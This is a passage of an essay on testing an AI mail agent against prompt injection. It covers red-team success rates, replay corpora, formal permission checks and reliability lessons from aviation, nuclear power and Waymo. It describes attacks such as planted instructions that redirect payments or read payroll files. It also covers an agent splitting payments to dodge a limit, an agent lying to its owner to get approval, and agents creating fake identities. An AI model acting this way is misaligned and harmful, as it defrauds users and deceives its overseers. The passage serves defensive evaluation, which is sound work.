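If d is 5%, as it might be for an old list of attacks, the probability barely falls, from 90% to 89.5%. If d is 50%, it falls to 82%, and if d is 95%, it falls to 31%. So only a search that is very likely to succeed makes much difference. The developer's initial 90% is a guess, but published results make a high figure reasonable. In Gray Swan's competition, people found successful attacks against all 13 models.

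Even a large search reveals little about d if it uses the wrong kind of attack. AI4I (2026) tested leading models for jailbreaks and ran about 50,000 attempts with fixed templates against each. At most 0.2% succeeded. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from adaptive attacks, which use feedback to revise their attempts, and these usually succeeded within the first one or two revisions.

Even two serious attempts to attack the same model can produce very different success rates. Besides the automated coding test, Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 reports a one-week contest in which Gray Swan paid expert red-teamers for successful attacks. Overall, 0.19% of attacks succeeded against each of Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, the lowest rate of any model, compared with 3.08% for GPT-5.5 and up to 14.29% for others. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.41% of the time in the contest's coding scenarios and 7.03%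 of the time in the automated coding test, a rate 17 times as high.

The contest and the automated test used different scenarios and counted successful attacks differently. In the contest, each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, so nobody could raise the rate by reusing a discovery. An attack success rate therefore depends on the attacker and the rules of the test as well as the model.

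The term "adaptive" also needs qualifying, because Gray Swan trained its coding attacker on the same scenarios with earlier models and then transferred it to the newer ones. The attacker succeeded in 12.7% of tries against Sonnet 4.6, one of the models it was trained on. The 0.31% for Sonnet 5 measures how well attacks developed on other models transfer to it. An attacker trained on Sonnet 5 itself might do better.

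Anthropic argues that its tests are also harsher than reality because real attackers usually can't see the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is a fair point about an attacker who can only email a stranger's inbox, but attackers can often practise elsewhere. In the web study, pages developed against one model worked 84% to 95% of the time on two others behind the same defences, without further changes. The pages were selected for having done well, and all three models were fairly small. Practising against the mail agent would be easier still, because anyone can sign up as a customer and attack their own account.

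The developer can roughly estimate d by having the red team attack an older version of the agent with a known weakness, without telling the team what it is. If the team misses the weakness, its failure to find one in the new version is weak evidence that the new version is safe. If the team finds it, that is only mildly reassuring, because known weaknesses tend to be easier to find. A report of a failed search should state how many attempts the team made, how experienced its members were, what they knew about the agent, and whether they could see its responses and revise their attacks.

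A passing result also goes out of date as attackers improve. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a coding test in February 2026. By June, attacks succeeded 7.03% of the time against the newer Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's coding test. The newer model may have been weaker, or the test may have been harder. If the test was harder, the February result reflected the attackers' limits as well as the model's strength.

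### Adding successful attacks to the corpus

Suppose a red team finds 40 emails that make the mail agent pay a stranger. The developer changes the agent until none of the 40 works and adds them to the replay corpus, which now has 3,040 traces and no violations. The bound on the violation rate in ordinary traffic doesn't change, because the 40 emails weren't drawn at random from that traffic. The new traces mainly guard against the same attacks working again.

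That protection is useful because attackers reuse what works. Gray Swan's competition, for example, included 63 nearly identical attacks. AI4I's figure of 0.2% for fixed templates also suggests that developers can suppress known types of attack quite thoroughly. But each of the 40 should run several times per release, since a single replay can easily miss an attack that works only some of the time.

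Protection against new attacks is much weaker. Nasr et al. broke defences whose developers had trained models on large sets of known attacks, hoping the models would also resist unfamiliar ones. They found that a defence tuned to block a fixed set of attacks did not generalise, and that much the same attacks worked with or without it. He et al. attribute such failures partly to narrow training sets, in which many examples use the same few approaches.

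Training on more varied attacks may help. He and colleagues trained a defence on attacks chosen for their variety and taught the model to check each action against the user's request. All six of their adaptive attacks then succeeded less than 10% of the time, with averages of 2.9% and 3.8% on the two models. The test set was again small and selected, and an attack they didn't try could succeed more often.

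Training on known attacks can also make an agent less useful. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector for web agents on their attack pages. Before retraining, 87% to 92% of attacks got through, and afterwards none did. But retraining also raised the detector's false alarm rate on pop-ups where legitimate notices had replaced the malicious content, from 1.1% to 76.7% for the browser agent, and to 38.9% for the agent that sees only screenshots. The attack success rates before retraining match those for the fixed pages, so the researchers probably tested the detector on those same pages, and the result doesn't show how it would do against attacks revised to get past it.

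For each attack in the corpus, the mail agent's developer should therefore include a harmless email that resembles it, such as a real supplier's notice of a new bank account. The replay will then show whether the agent has started refusing to process real notices.

Anthropic had to replace a fixed benchmark of attacks that thousands of red-teamers had developed, because its recent models resisted nearly all of them and the scores no longer distinguished between versions. The new set contains 1,130 attacks, which participants in a competition developed against an earlier group of models. Anthropic therefore warns that scores for those models are not directly comparable with scores for later ones.

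The developer will learn more by keeping the method that produced the 40 emails and running it again on every new version. AutoDojo's attacker needs only six rounds per target, few enough to run before each release, and human red-teamers can join in for major changes. The new search can start from the 40 old emails but should not be limited to them, because the change that stopped those emails may have created a different vulnerability.

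## When a permission check decides instead of the model

The developer can put payments behind a permission check, which is ordinary access-control software with fixed rules. Even if a thief's email persuades the mail agent to request a payment to a stranger, the email can't change the rules that decide whether the payment goes through.

With such a check, the developer has to show that the rules refuse every payment the customer hasn't authorised and that every payment passes through the check, but no longer has to show how the model responds to every possible email. Software can verify much of the first point for all requests at once, and the second takes a modest number of well-chosen tests.

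None of this applies to a check that is itself a language model. Anthropic's check for Claude Code, for example, can misjudge a request just as an agent can, so it needs the same sampling and red-teaming. Even if a check blocks every unauthorized payment, each request for one still counts as an attempted violation.

### Analysing the rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Cedar, a language for writing access rules. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts an agent's tool calls and checks each one against Cedar rules. The mail agent's main rule might permit a payment if the account is on the customer's approved list and the amount is within the customer's limit.

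*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a deliberately limited language for writing permission rules. It allows a request only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. Rules have no side effects or general loops, so a decision always finishes, and the same request with the same stored data always gets the same answer.

These limits make it possible to analyse the rules without running them on examples. Cedar's symbolic compiler leaves the account, the amount, the approved list and the limit as unknowns and translates the rules into a logical formula. A solver then either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. The developer asks it for a request r such that:

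allowed(r) and payment(r) and not (approved(r) and amount(r) ≤ limit(r))

If the solver proves that no such request exists, every payment the rules allow goes to an approved account and stays within the limit. The proof covers every request that fits the declared data types, including ones nobody has thought of. The amount alone can take about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> values, and a replay of 3,000 traces would try a few thousand of them.

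If a bad request does exist, the solver returns it as an example. Cutler and colleagues imagine a to-do-list app whose rules forbid interns to create lists, and someone who tidies up those rules. The shorter rules also stopped interns from viewing their own lists, and the solver produced an intern's request that the old rules allowed and the new ones refused. Questions about their three example apps took 75.1 milliseconds each on average. AWS has since released tools that can also check whether a change to the rules grants any new permissions, which the mail agent's developer would want to know before every release.

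The analysis depends on an exact translation. Torlak (2026) warns in *SymCert* that subtle mistakes in the translation can silently invalidate a result and are hard to catch by testing. Cutler and colleagues had proved on paper that their translation was exact, and Torlak's framework includes a compiler verified in the proof assistant Lean. The engine that decides live requests is separate code. Cutler and colleagues compared it with a Lean model on random inputs, and their testing found nearly two dozen bugs. The developer therefore still relies partly on testing the engine, but it is a small deterministic program and much easier to test than a language model.

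The approved list is one of the unknowns, so the result holds for any list and can't show that a particular list is right. If a thief's account gets onto the list, the rules allow the payment.

### What replay still has to test

Once the rules are sound, the most likely faults are in how the check connects to the rest of the system. The payment service may have a second function that doesn't go through the check. The code that translates tool calls may send amounts in dollars to a check that expects cents, so a $90,000 payment is read as $900 and passes a $1,000 limit. The software may also let a call through when the check times out.

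Replay can find faults in the permission check without a random sample. If the agent has 12 tools, 24 requests are enough to try one allowed and one forbidden call for each. A few more can cover amounts just above and below the limit, an outdated list, and a check that is down. The check is deterministic, so most of these requests need only one run.

The developer's 3,000 clean traces are a poor test of the check. None of them contains an unauthorised request, so a check that allowed everything would give the same result.

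### One request under four schemes

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) uses a method called paired replay to separate what a model requests from what happens next. An agent starts a task and reads a document with a planted instruction. The test system records the model's next request, then submits the same request under four authorisation schemes, restoring the files and accounts to their earlier state each time. If the model were run afresh for each scheme, one scheme might receive a deletion request and another a harmless read, and the comparison would partly reflect luck.

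The schemes differ in what they check:

- A broad token identifies the agent and its task but sets no limit on actions.
- A scoped token also lists the permitted actions and the files, mailboxes or accounts they apply to.
- A sender-constrained token adds proof that the sender holds a secret key, so a stolen token is useless on its own.
- The last scheme sends each request to a separate program, Open Policy Agent, which applies the same scope.

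Hagverdiyev wrote 128 scenarios, divided equally among files, calendars, mail and payments. In one, the user asks for a summary of an inventory file, and the planted text is an instruction to read the payroll file instead. Five small open models attempted each scenario ten times.

| Model | Valid decisions after reading the planted text | Requests outside the task's authority | Executed with the broad token | Executed under each scoped scheme |
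|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 (35.5%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 (37.8%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 (36.7%) | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 (8.9%) | 0 |
| Total | 6,374 | 2,054 | 1,649 (25.9%) | 0 |

The models made 2,054 requests outside their authority. Of these, 1,649 ran with the broad token, and none ran under any of the three scoped schemes. The other 405 failed even with the broad token, for instance because the model named a calendar that didn't exist, so the scoped schemes prevented 1,649 violations, not 2,054. They also allowed all 2,463 tool requests within the task's authority.

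Hagverdiyev notes that a correctly enforced rule should let no harmful requests through. The study's confidence intervals come from resampling the observed scenarios, so when every result is zero, the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Hagverdiyev warns that this doesn't make zero certain on unseen tasks. Even if the 128 scenarios were a random sample, which they aren't, the upper bound on the share of scenarios in which a harmful request gets through would be 2.3%. A better reason to expect zero on other tasks is that the rule is simple enough to analyse.

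The study also gave each model one more decision after a refusal, which shows how agents respond to being refused. Re-checking old traces can't show this. With the scoped token, 86% of refusals led to a permitted action or no action (from 54% for Mistral to 100% for Qwen3), and no harmful call ran. Doing nothing counted as safe, so these figures don't show whether the agents finished their tasks.

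Two hosted models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3, made 487 valid decisions after reading planted text. None was out of scope, so these decisions did not test whether the check blocks forbidden requests. To test the check with a model that behaves this well, a developer has to write the forbidden requests by hand.

### Forbidden requests sent straight to the check

*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate permission check. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions, their order and number, and where each sensitive detail may come from. Ordinary code then enforces the contract. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill, the agent may take the amount from the bill, but nothing in the bill can add a second payment.

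Liao and colleagues altered valid requests to make 82 forbidden ones. Each took a detail from the wrong source, widened the scope of an action, skipped a required step or repeated an action. They submitted these requests directly, so the model's behaviour couldn't affect the result. The check refused all 82. When they kept the contract but switched off its enforcement at runtime, the system refused only 11.4%.

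Of 100 attacks on the whole system, made with full knowledge of its design, two succeeded, and both redirected payments. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill in which the attacker had written their own account number. The number came from the right file, so the check accepted it. In the other, a forged notice from the landlord changed the recipient of the rent as well as the amount. The contract set no condition on the recipient, which is an optional field when an agent updates an existing payment.

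The 98 failed attacks are weaker evidence for the check than they seem, because the check explicitly refused only 12 of them. Another 47 never led to a high-risk action, partly because of how the model reacted. In the remaining 39, the agent used a high-risk tool but stayed within the task's authority.

Reviewing the contracts did not reveal the missing condition either. Liao and colleagues compared the contracts for all 97 user tasks in the benchmark with hand-made reference contracts and found none too permissive. The rent task was one of the 97, so its reference contract presumably also left the recipient unrestricted.

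### Permissions that outlast their use

A permission that was right when the agent first needed it can become wrong if it outlasts that need. If the owner approves one payment to a new payee and the approval stays in force, an attacker can exploit it with a later email. An ordinary replay won't show the problem if the old traces contain no attempt to use the leftover permission.

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts, at each step, the permissions an agent still holds but no longer needs. Suppose a task has three steps: read a file, change a setting and send a message. If the agent keeps every permission to the end, it holds the read permission for two steps too long and the settings permission for one, for a total of three. Granting each permission only when the agent first needs it doesn't lower that total, so permissions also have to expire.

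Yu and colleagues replayed the same requests from 12 invented workflows under four policies. The total averaged 13 under each of the three policies that never withdrew a permission, and zero under the one that withdrew each permission after its step. They then gave a small model, Qwen2 7B, a mail task. After the model sent an approved message, it received a fake delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another message to an outsider. The model tried to send the second message in all 12 runs with the fake receipt. That message went out in all nine runs with lasting permissions and in none of the three where the permission had expired.

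The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not how often. Repeated runs produced the same sequence of actions. The expiring policy relied on the researchers' knowledge of what each step needed, which a real check wouldn't have. The rules also covered only the type of action. A rule that named the permitted recipients would have stopped the second message even without an expiry.

### A proved boundary and a measured defence

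*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proves one property of an agent system and measures another. The system ranks every input by the channel it came through, with the operator's instructions at the top, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. A combination of inputs takes the rank of its lowest-ranked input, and an action runs only if the inputs that control it rank high enough.

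There are few ranks, so a program could check 8,729 combinations of inputs. A low-ranked input could not authorise an action or change the task in any of them. The result extends to any number of inputs, because adding an input never raises the rank of a combination.

In tests with adaptive attacks, all 12 attempts to trigger an unauthorised action failed. Those failures alone would put an upper bound of 22% on the attacks' success rate. The proof supports a much stronger claim, as long as every input has the right label and the trusted software works as intended. It covers what can authorise an action, but doesn't show that details taken from a document, such as an account number, are correct.

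Shkolnikov has no such proof for the text the model writes. The system removes commands from documents and tells the model how far to trust each source. With a Gemma 4 26B model, this raised the share of fixed attacks that failed from 27% to 94%. The share was 87% against adaptive attackers, with 30 scenarios per attacker type. The successful attacks only changed the answer, for example by turning it into a haiku. The mail agent's text can do more harm, because the owner reads it before approving a payment.

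### Rules that miss what the user meant

A solver compares rules with a stated requirement, which may itself be wrong. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks written requirements into small statements and has a person or a model approve each one. It then generates Cedar rules until the solver confirms that they fit the approved statements. In a test on 200 cases, 197 sets of rules passed, but only 178 allowed exactly the same requests as an independently prepared reference, so about one verified set in ten was too strict or too loose. Without these steps, the same model produced only 132 matching sets.

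In one of their examples, a musician wants her band members to be able to download her new album. If the rules record "band member" as a role, a member of any band can download it, and no later check can detect that this reading is wrong. The mail agent's developer could make the same mistake with a rule that compares the supplier's name with the approved list and ignores the account number. The solver would confirm that every payment goes to an approved supplier, even if the money went to the thief's account.

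### Misuse within the rules

Rules that match the user's intentions can still allow misuse. In one of Hagverdiyev's pilot runs, an agent paid a legitimate bill twice, and the scope allowed the second payment because it didn't limit the number of payments. A check also can't detect when an agent archives an email the owner wanted to keep. For violations like these, the developer still depends on the bound of about 1 in 1,000 for ordinary mail, and on red-teaming for attacks.

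Rules can at least cap the damage. If a permission check enforces a daily limit of $5,000 and allows payments only to approved accounts, no email can make the agent pay out more than that in a day or pay any other account. No number of clean traces would support such a claim. The limit depends on a reliable running total. Suppose the agent has paid $4,200 and requests two $800 payments at the same moment. If the check approves both before updating the total, the agent will have paid $5,800.

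### Harmful sequences of permitted steps

Two permitted actions can also be harmful together. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example from software deployment. An agent may select an unreviewed version of a program, and it may send live traffic to the selected version, but it mustn't do both unless a review happens in between. The request to send traffic is the same with or without the review, so a check with no memory will either allow the harmful sequence or block the legitimate one.

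Zhu and Wang's own check tracks earlier steps and how the agent's plan changes. It prevented every forbidden outcome in 48 cases where the plan had drifted from the task, and let all 48 matching legitimate cases finish. These cases had a fixed list of possible actions and states, which an agent reading real mail doesn't have.

The mail agent could get around a $1,000 limit by splitting a $9,000 invoice into ten payments of $900. It could also pay a thief if it gained permission to update suppliers' bank details, since the permission check would allow both the account change and the payment to an approved supplier. A check can refuse the payment if the software records the earlier step, for example by marking an account as unreviewed after any change.

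### Routes around the check

A check controls only the calls that reach it. The AWS gateway blocks tool traffic by default, but only traffic that goes through it, and Zhu and Wang's guarantee does not cover unregistered channels. If the mail agent can also browse the web, it might sign in to the bank's website with a password it finds in the mailbox. In the UK AISI incident, an agent with internet access even created fake identities. The developer should therefore keep bank credentials out of the agent's reach and try to make a payment from the agent's machine without going through the check.

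The agent can also get around the check through the owner. It might ask the owner to approve a new account and falsely claim that the supplier confirmed the change by phone. If the owner agrees, the check allows the payment without any rule failing. This is a realistic risk because people tend to stop reading permission prompts closely. TraceGrant's design offers a partial remedy for some risky requests, in which trusted software shows the user the exact action and its details, and any change to those details requires a new decision. The mail agent's developer could do the same and show the old account number beside the new one, so that the owner doesn't have to rely on the model's explanation.

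## What failure-free testing can prove in aviation, nuclear power and driving

The mail agent's developer still depends on counting clean runs to test for faults that a permission check can't catch, such as archiving the wrong email. Engineers of aircraft, reactors and cars have used the same kind of count as evidence for decades, often to try to rule out failures thousands of times rarer.

### The billion-hour requirement

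The best-known target in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the target is less extreme than it sounds. If one system on each of 1,000 aircraft just met it, the fleet would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Every aircraft has many critical systems, which adds to the risk.

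Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to test software against such a target. Flight software runs the same program on new inputs about ten times a second. If each input has a small, constant chance p of causing a failure, and the program handles K inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is:

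1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

The failure rate is Kp per hour, so the average wait for a failure is 1/(Kp) hours. At one failure per billion hours, a test of a single system would run for about 114,000 years on average before the system failed. Butler and Finelli's example is ten times stricter, with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight. Testing n copies at once divides the average wait by n.

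| Copies under test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A failure-free test takes even longer. After T hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the hourly failure rate is about 3/T, just as the bound is about 3/n per run after n clean runs. Showing a rate below one failure per billion hours therefore takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years on one system.

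Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies. Software agents are much easier to copy. If each run takes five minutes, 1,000 copies of the mail agent could complete the 3 million runs needed to rule out a violation rate of 1 in a million in about ten days. But the developer would also need 3 million realistic inputs, which is 300 days of mail at 10,000 runs a day, and a grader that could check every run. Butler and Finelli also say that working out whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it.

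### Debugging and redundancy

Engineers hoped to avoid such long tests by measuring how a program's failure rate falls as they remove bugs, then extending the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. The fitted trend implied that the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs, but testing at ten inputs a second would take about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug alone.

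The trend slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

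Redundancy looked more promising, but its benefit depends on whether the redundant programs fail independently. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, and the system acts on a majority vote. If each program fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is then about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, Butler and Finelli say, that chance could be anything up to about 1 in 100.

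Programmers tend to find the same things difficult, so it is doubtful that their versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each, and several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. A feasible test also can't establish independence at very low failure rates. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably produce no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would estimate the system's failure rate at about 3 in 10 billion hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

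The mail agent's developer could make the same mistake after adding a second model to review the first one's actions. Suppose the agent oversteps once in 1,000 runs and the reviewer misses one planted violation in 1,000. Multiplying these rates to claim one uncaught violation in a million runs is right only if the reviewer catches the agent's real violations as reliably as the planted ones. An email that misleads one model may well mislead the other, especially if both come from the same company.

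Aviation dealt with the problem by approving software without requiring anyone to measure its failure rate at the level the aircraft needs. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the billion-hour requirement excludes software faults. The industry's software standard, DO-178C, also gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from measures such as how quickly developers find defects. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's reason, which is that existing methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". DO-178C instead sets rules for how developers specify, review and test the code, with stricter rules for more critical software.

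### Even odds of lasting as long again

Forecasting how likely a system is to fail requires some belief about its failure rate before the test, so an upper bound alone isn't enough. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if an assessor starts with very little knowledge, t hours without a failure give only about even odds of another t hours without one.

To see why, let λ be the failure rate per hour. The chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). If the assessor considered every value of λ equally plausible before the test, the probability density of λ after t clean hours is t e^(−λt). The chance of surviving s more hours is then the average of e^(−λs) over that density:

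∫ e^(−λs) t e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this is one half. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion clean hours first.

The same formula works for runs. After 3,000 clean runs, the mail agent has about a 3,000/13,000 chance, or 23%, of getting through its first 10,000 runs without a violation. This is consistent with the upper bound of 1 violation in 1,000 runs, at which an agent doing 10,000 runs a day would average ten violations a day.

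The 23% depends heavily on the starting belief, and a clean test can't show which starting belief is right. Treating all rates as equally plausible gives a lot of weight to very unreliable agents. Another common choice for an assessor with little knowledge is a starting density proportional to 1/√λ, which makes the chance of survival √(t/(t + s)). That gives 71% instead of 50% for another t hours, and 48% instead of 23% for the mail agent's first day.

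### Demands on a reactor's shutdown system

A reactor's emergency shutdown system is on standby nearly all the time, so its hours without failure are a poor measure of its reliability. Engineers instead use the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails when reactor conditions require a shutdown.

Statistical testing of the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, used demands as its unit. Each test simulates the signals from a developing plant fault and checks whether the system responds correctly. Under the zero-failure formula, about 4,600 demands without a failure show with 99% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is below 1 in 1,000, and 2,995 show it with 95% confidence.

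Operating experience would take 4,600 years to provide the same evidence if real demands came once a year. A simulation can shorten the wait between demands, which is why testing works so much better here than for flight controls. Butler and Finelli calculated that, for their own requirement, a test that takes 1.14 million years at ten inputs a second would take 1.3 years for a system that gets one input a day, if each input still took only a tenth of a second to test. They warn that slower systems usually need longer for each input, so the real saving would be smaller.

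A 1 in 1,000 chance of failure per demand would be unacceptable for flight controls but can be good enough for a shutdown system. With one demand a year, such a system would fail to stop the reactor about once in 1,000 years, and Sizewell B has a second shutdown system that does not rely on software. The chance of both failing together is much lower if their failures are independent. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". Sizewell B's figure fits that description, and the plant's design doesn't require the software to do much better.

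Each run of the mail agent resembles a demand on a reactor's shutdown system, and its 3,000 clean traces support almost the same bound on failure probability as a test of shutdown software would. But the agent's inputs are much harder to sample. Plant engineers can list the main ways a pipe or pump might fail, simulate the resulting temperatures and pressures, and check whether the software shuts the reactor down in time. Nobody has a comparable model of what customers and suppliers will write, and the right response to an email varies from one customer to another.

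### The operational profile

All these counts assume that the test inputs follow the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in use. For a shutdown system, the profile includes how often a burst pipe causes a demand and how quickly the pressure falls. For the mail agent, it includes how many emails contain invoices and how many of those come from new suppliers.

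Littlewood and Strigini stress that software's reliability cannot be separated from its environment. The same operating system can be dependable at one site and fail often at another. When they wrote, engineers could not use tests of a program in one environment to predict how reliable it would be in a different one.

Suppose 2,700 of the mail agent's traces came from shops and 300 from builders. At 95% confidence, the traces show a violation rate below 0.11% for shops and below 1.0% for builders. If the developer starts selling mainly to builders, the original bound of 0.1% no longer applies, even though the agent hasn't changed. If the next customers are law firms, the corpus gives no bound for them.

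### Software that is proven in use

Industrial companies often want to reuse software that has run for years elsewhere. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, lets them count that history as evidence of reliability under certain conditions. The standard ranks safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. The table gives the failure-free operating hours needed to support each level for a function in continuous use.

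| Level | Highest permitted failure rate | Clean hours at 95% confidence | Clean hours at 99% confidence | Time for 1,000 machines to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 460,000 | 12.5 days |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4 months |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 46 million | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 460 million | 34 years |

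A widely sold product can quickly accumulate the hours needed for the first three levels, so the other conditions usually matter more. The function must be clearly defined and limited, and the records must refer to the version the company wants to reuse. The function must receive the same mix of inputs in the new use as in the old one. Past runs must be independent of one another, and any failure in them must have been detectable.

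The last condition is easy to miss. If operators restarted a frozen controller without reporting it, the manufacturer's records would show no failures. Similarly, a year without complaints about the mail agent wouldn't count as a clean record, because an owner would probably notice a missing payment but not one wrongly archived newsletter.

The standard also recommends testing with random inputs, most strongly for SIL 4. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard acknowledges that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

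### Miles without a death

Self-driving cars, like the mail agent, face a changing mix of inputs, but human drivers give them a natural standard of comparison. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they meet that standard. They used the 2013 US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a trial, they found that 275 million miles without a death would show with 95% confidence that the cars' death rate was no higher than that average. The table includes their results for less severe outcomes. The times in brackets are for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

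| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to match it | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million (12.5 years) | 11 billion (500 years) |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million (2 months) | 161 million (7.3 years) |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million (1 month) | 65 million (3 years) |

The last column allows for failures during the test and requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Smaller improvements take far more miles to detect. Showing that a fleet causes 5% fewer deaths than human drivers would take 215 billion miles.

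The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. With one death, the distance rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not test-drive their cars far enough before release to show how safe they were in terms of deaths. They recommended other kinds of testing, pilot schemes, and rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in.

### Waymo's record

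Ten years later, Waymo's taxis have nearly covered that distance without a human driver. The company reports 271.3 million such miles by June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the taxis' crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The counts below are calculated from the reductions in crashes it reports.

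| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

These numbers are large enough to settle the comparison for injuries and airbag deployments. Waymo had only about three serious-injury crashes, but even there chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference. If we take the human figure as exact, the true reduction in these crashes is at least about 85%, at 95% confidence.

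Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, which it counts only as part of broader categories. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's study, human drivers would have about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. A fleet that was exactly as dangerous would have none about 5% of the time and at most one about 21% of the time, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of the study's 95% standard. The national rate is a rough comparison because it includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets.

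In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, did its own analysis of an earlier period, covering about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. For the latter kind, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

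The 68% also depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. During the years it covers, companies had to report even scrapes that most people wouldn't. The researchers kept 22% of the 736 public-road crashes they considered, which came from several companies. IIHS concludes that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies don't have to disclose how far their cars drive, and without mileage, researchers can't calculate a crash rate.

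Waymo has also used something close to replay to study deaths without waiting for them to happen. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about known kinds of fatal crash, but a set of human crashes can't include one that only the software would cause. Similarly, a corpus of the old mail agent's failures omits any new kind of failure in its successor.

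### Updates that reset the count

Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software. The company argues that safety researchers commonly pool versions, and even manufacturers, to measure a technology's overall effect. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the service has affected road safety so far, but it is much less informative about a new release. If the next version doubled the rate of injury crashes and drove 10 million miles, the pooled reduction would fall only from 82% to about 81%.

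Waymo approves new versions by testing each one against separate criteria, not by relying on the pooled driving record. It uses a safety case to judge whether that process is adequate, and after release it uses the driving record to check the process.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that repairing a program can undo earlier evidence of its reliability, because the repair can introduce a new fault and there is no limit to how much damage that fault could do. Most models of debugging assume instead that every repair works, or that occasional bad repairs average out. To be confident that the repaired program is at least as reliable as the old one, an engineer needs to be confident that the repair added no fault worse than the one it removed. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain that confidence except by running the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

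With conventional software, engineers can at least see which lines have changed, but replacing an agent's model can affect every decision the agent makes, and even one line added to its standing instructions becomes part of the input to every run. If the mail agent handles 10,000 runs a day and gets a new model each month, each version completes about 300,000 runs. If a grader checked all of them and found no violation, the upper bound on the violation rate would reach 1 in 100,000 just as the developer replaced the model. The next version would start with only its 3,000 replayed traces and a bound of 1 in 1,000.

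Restarting the count from zero every month seems too strict if 20 earlier versions all turned out well, but carrying over the whole count would treat the new model as if it were the old one. The developer needs a way to give the earlier record some weight without assuming more than it shows.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

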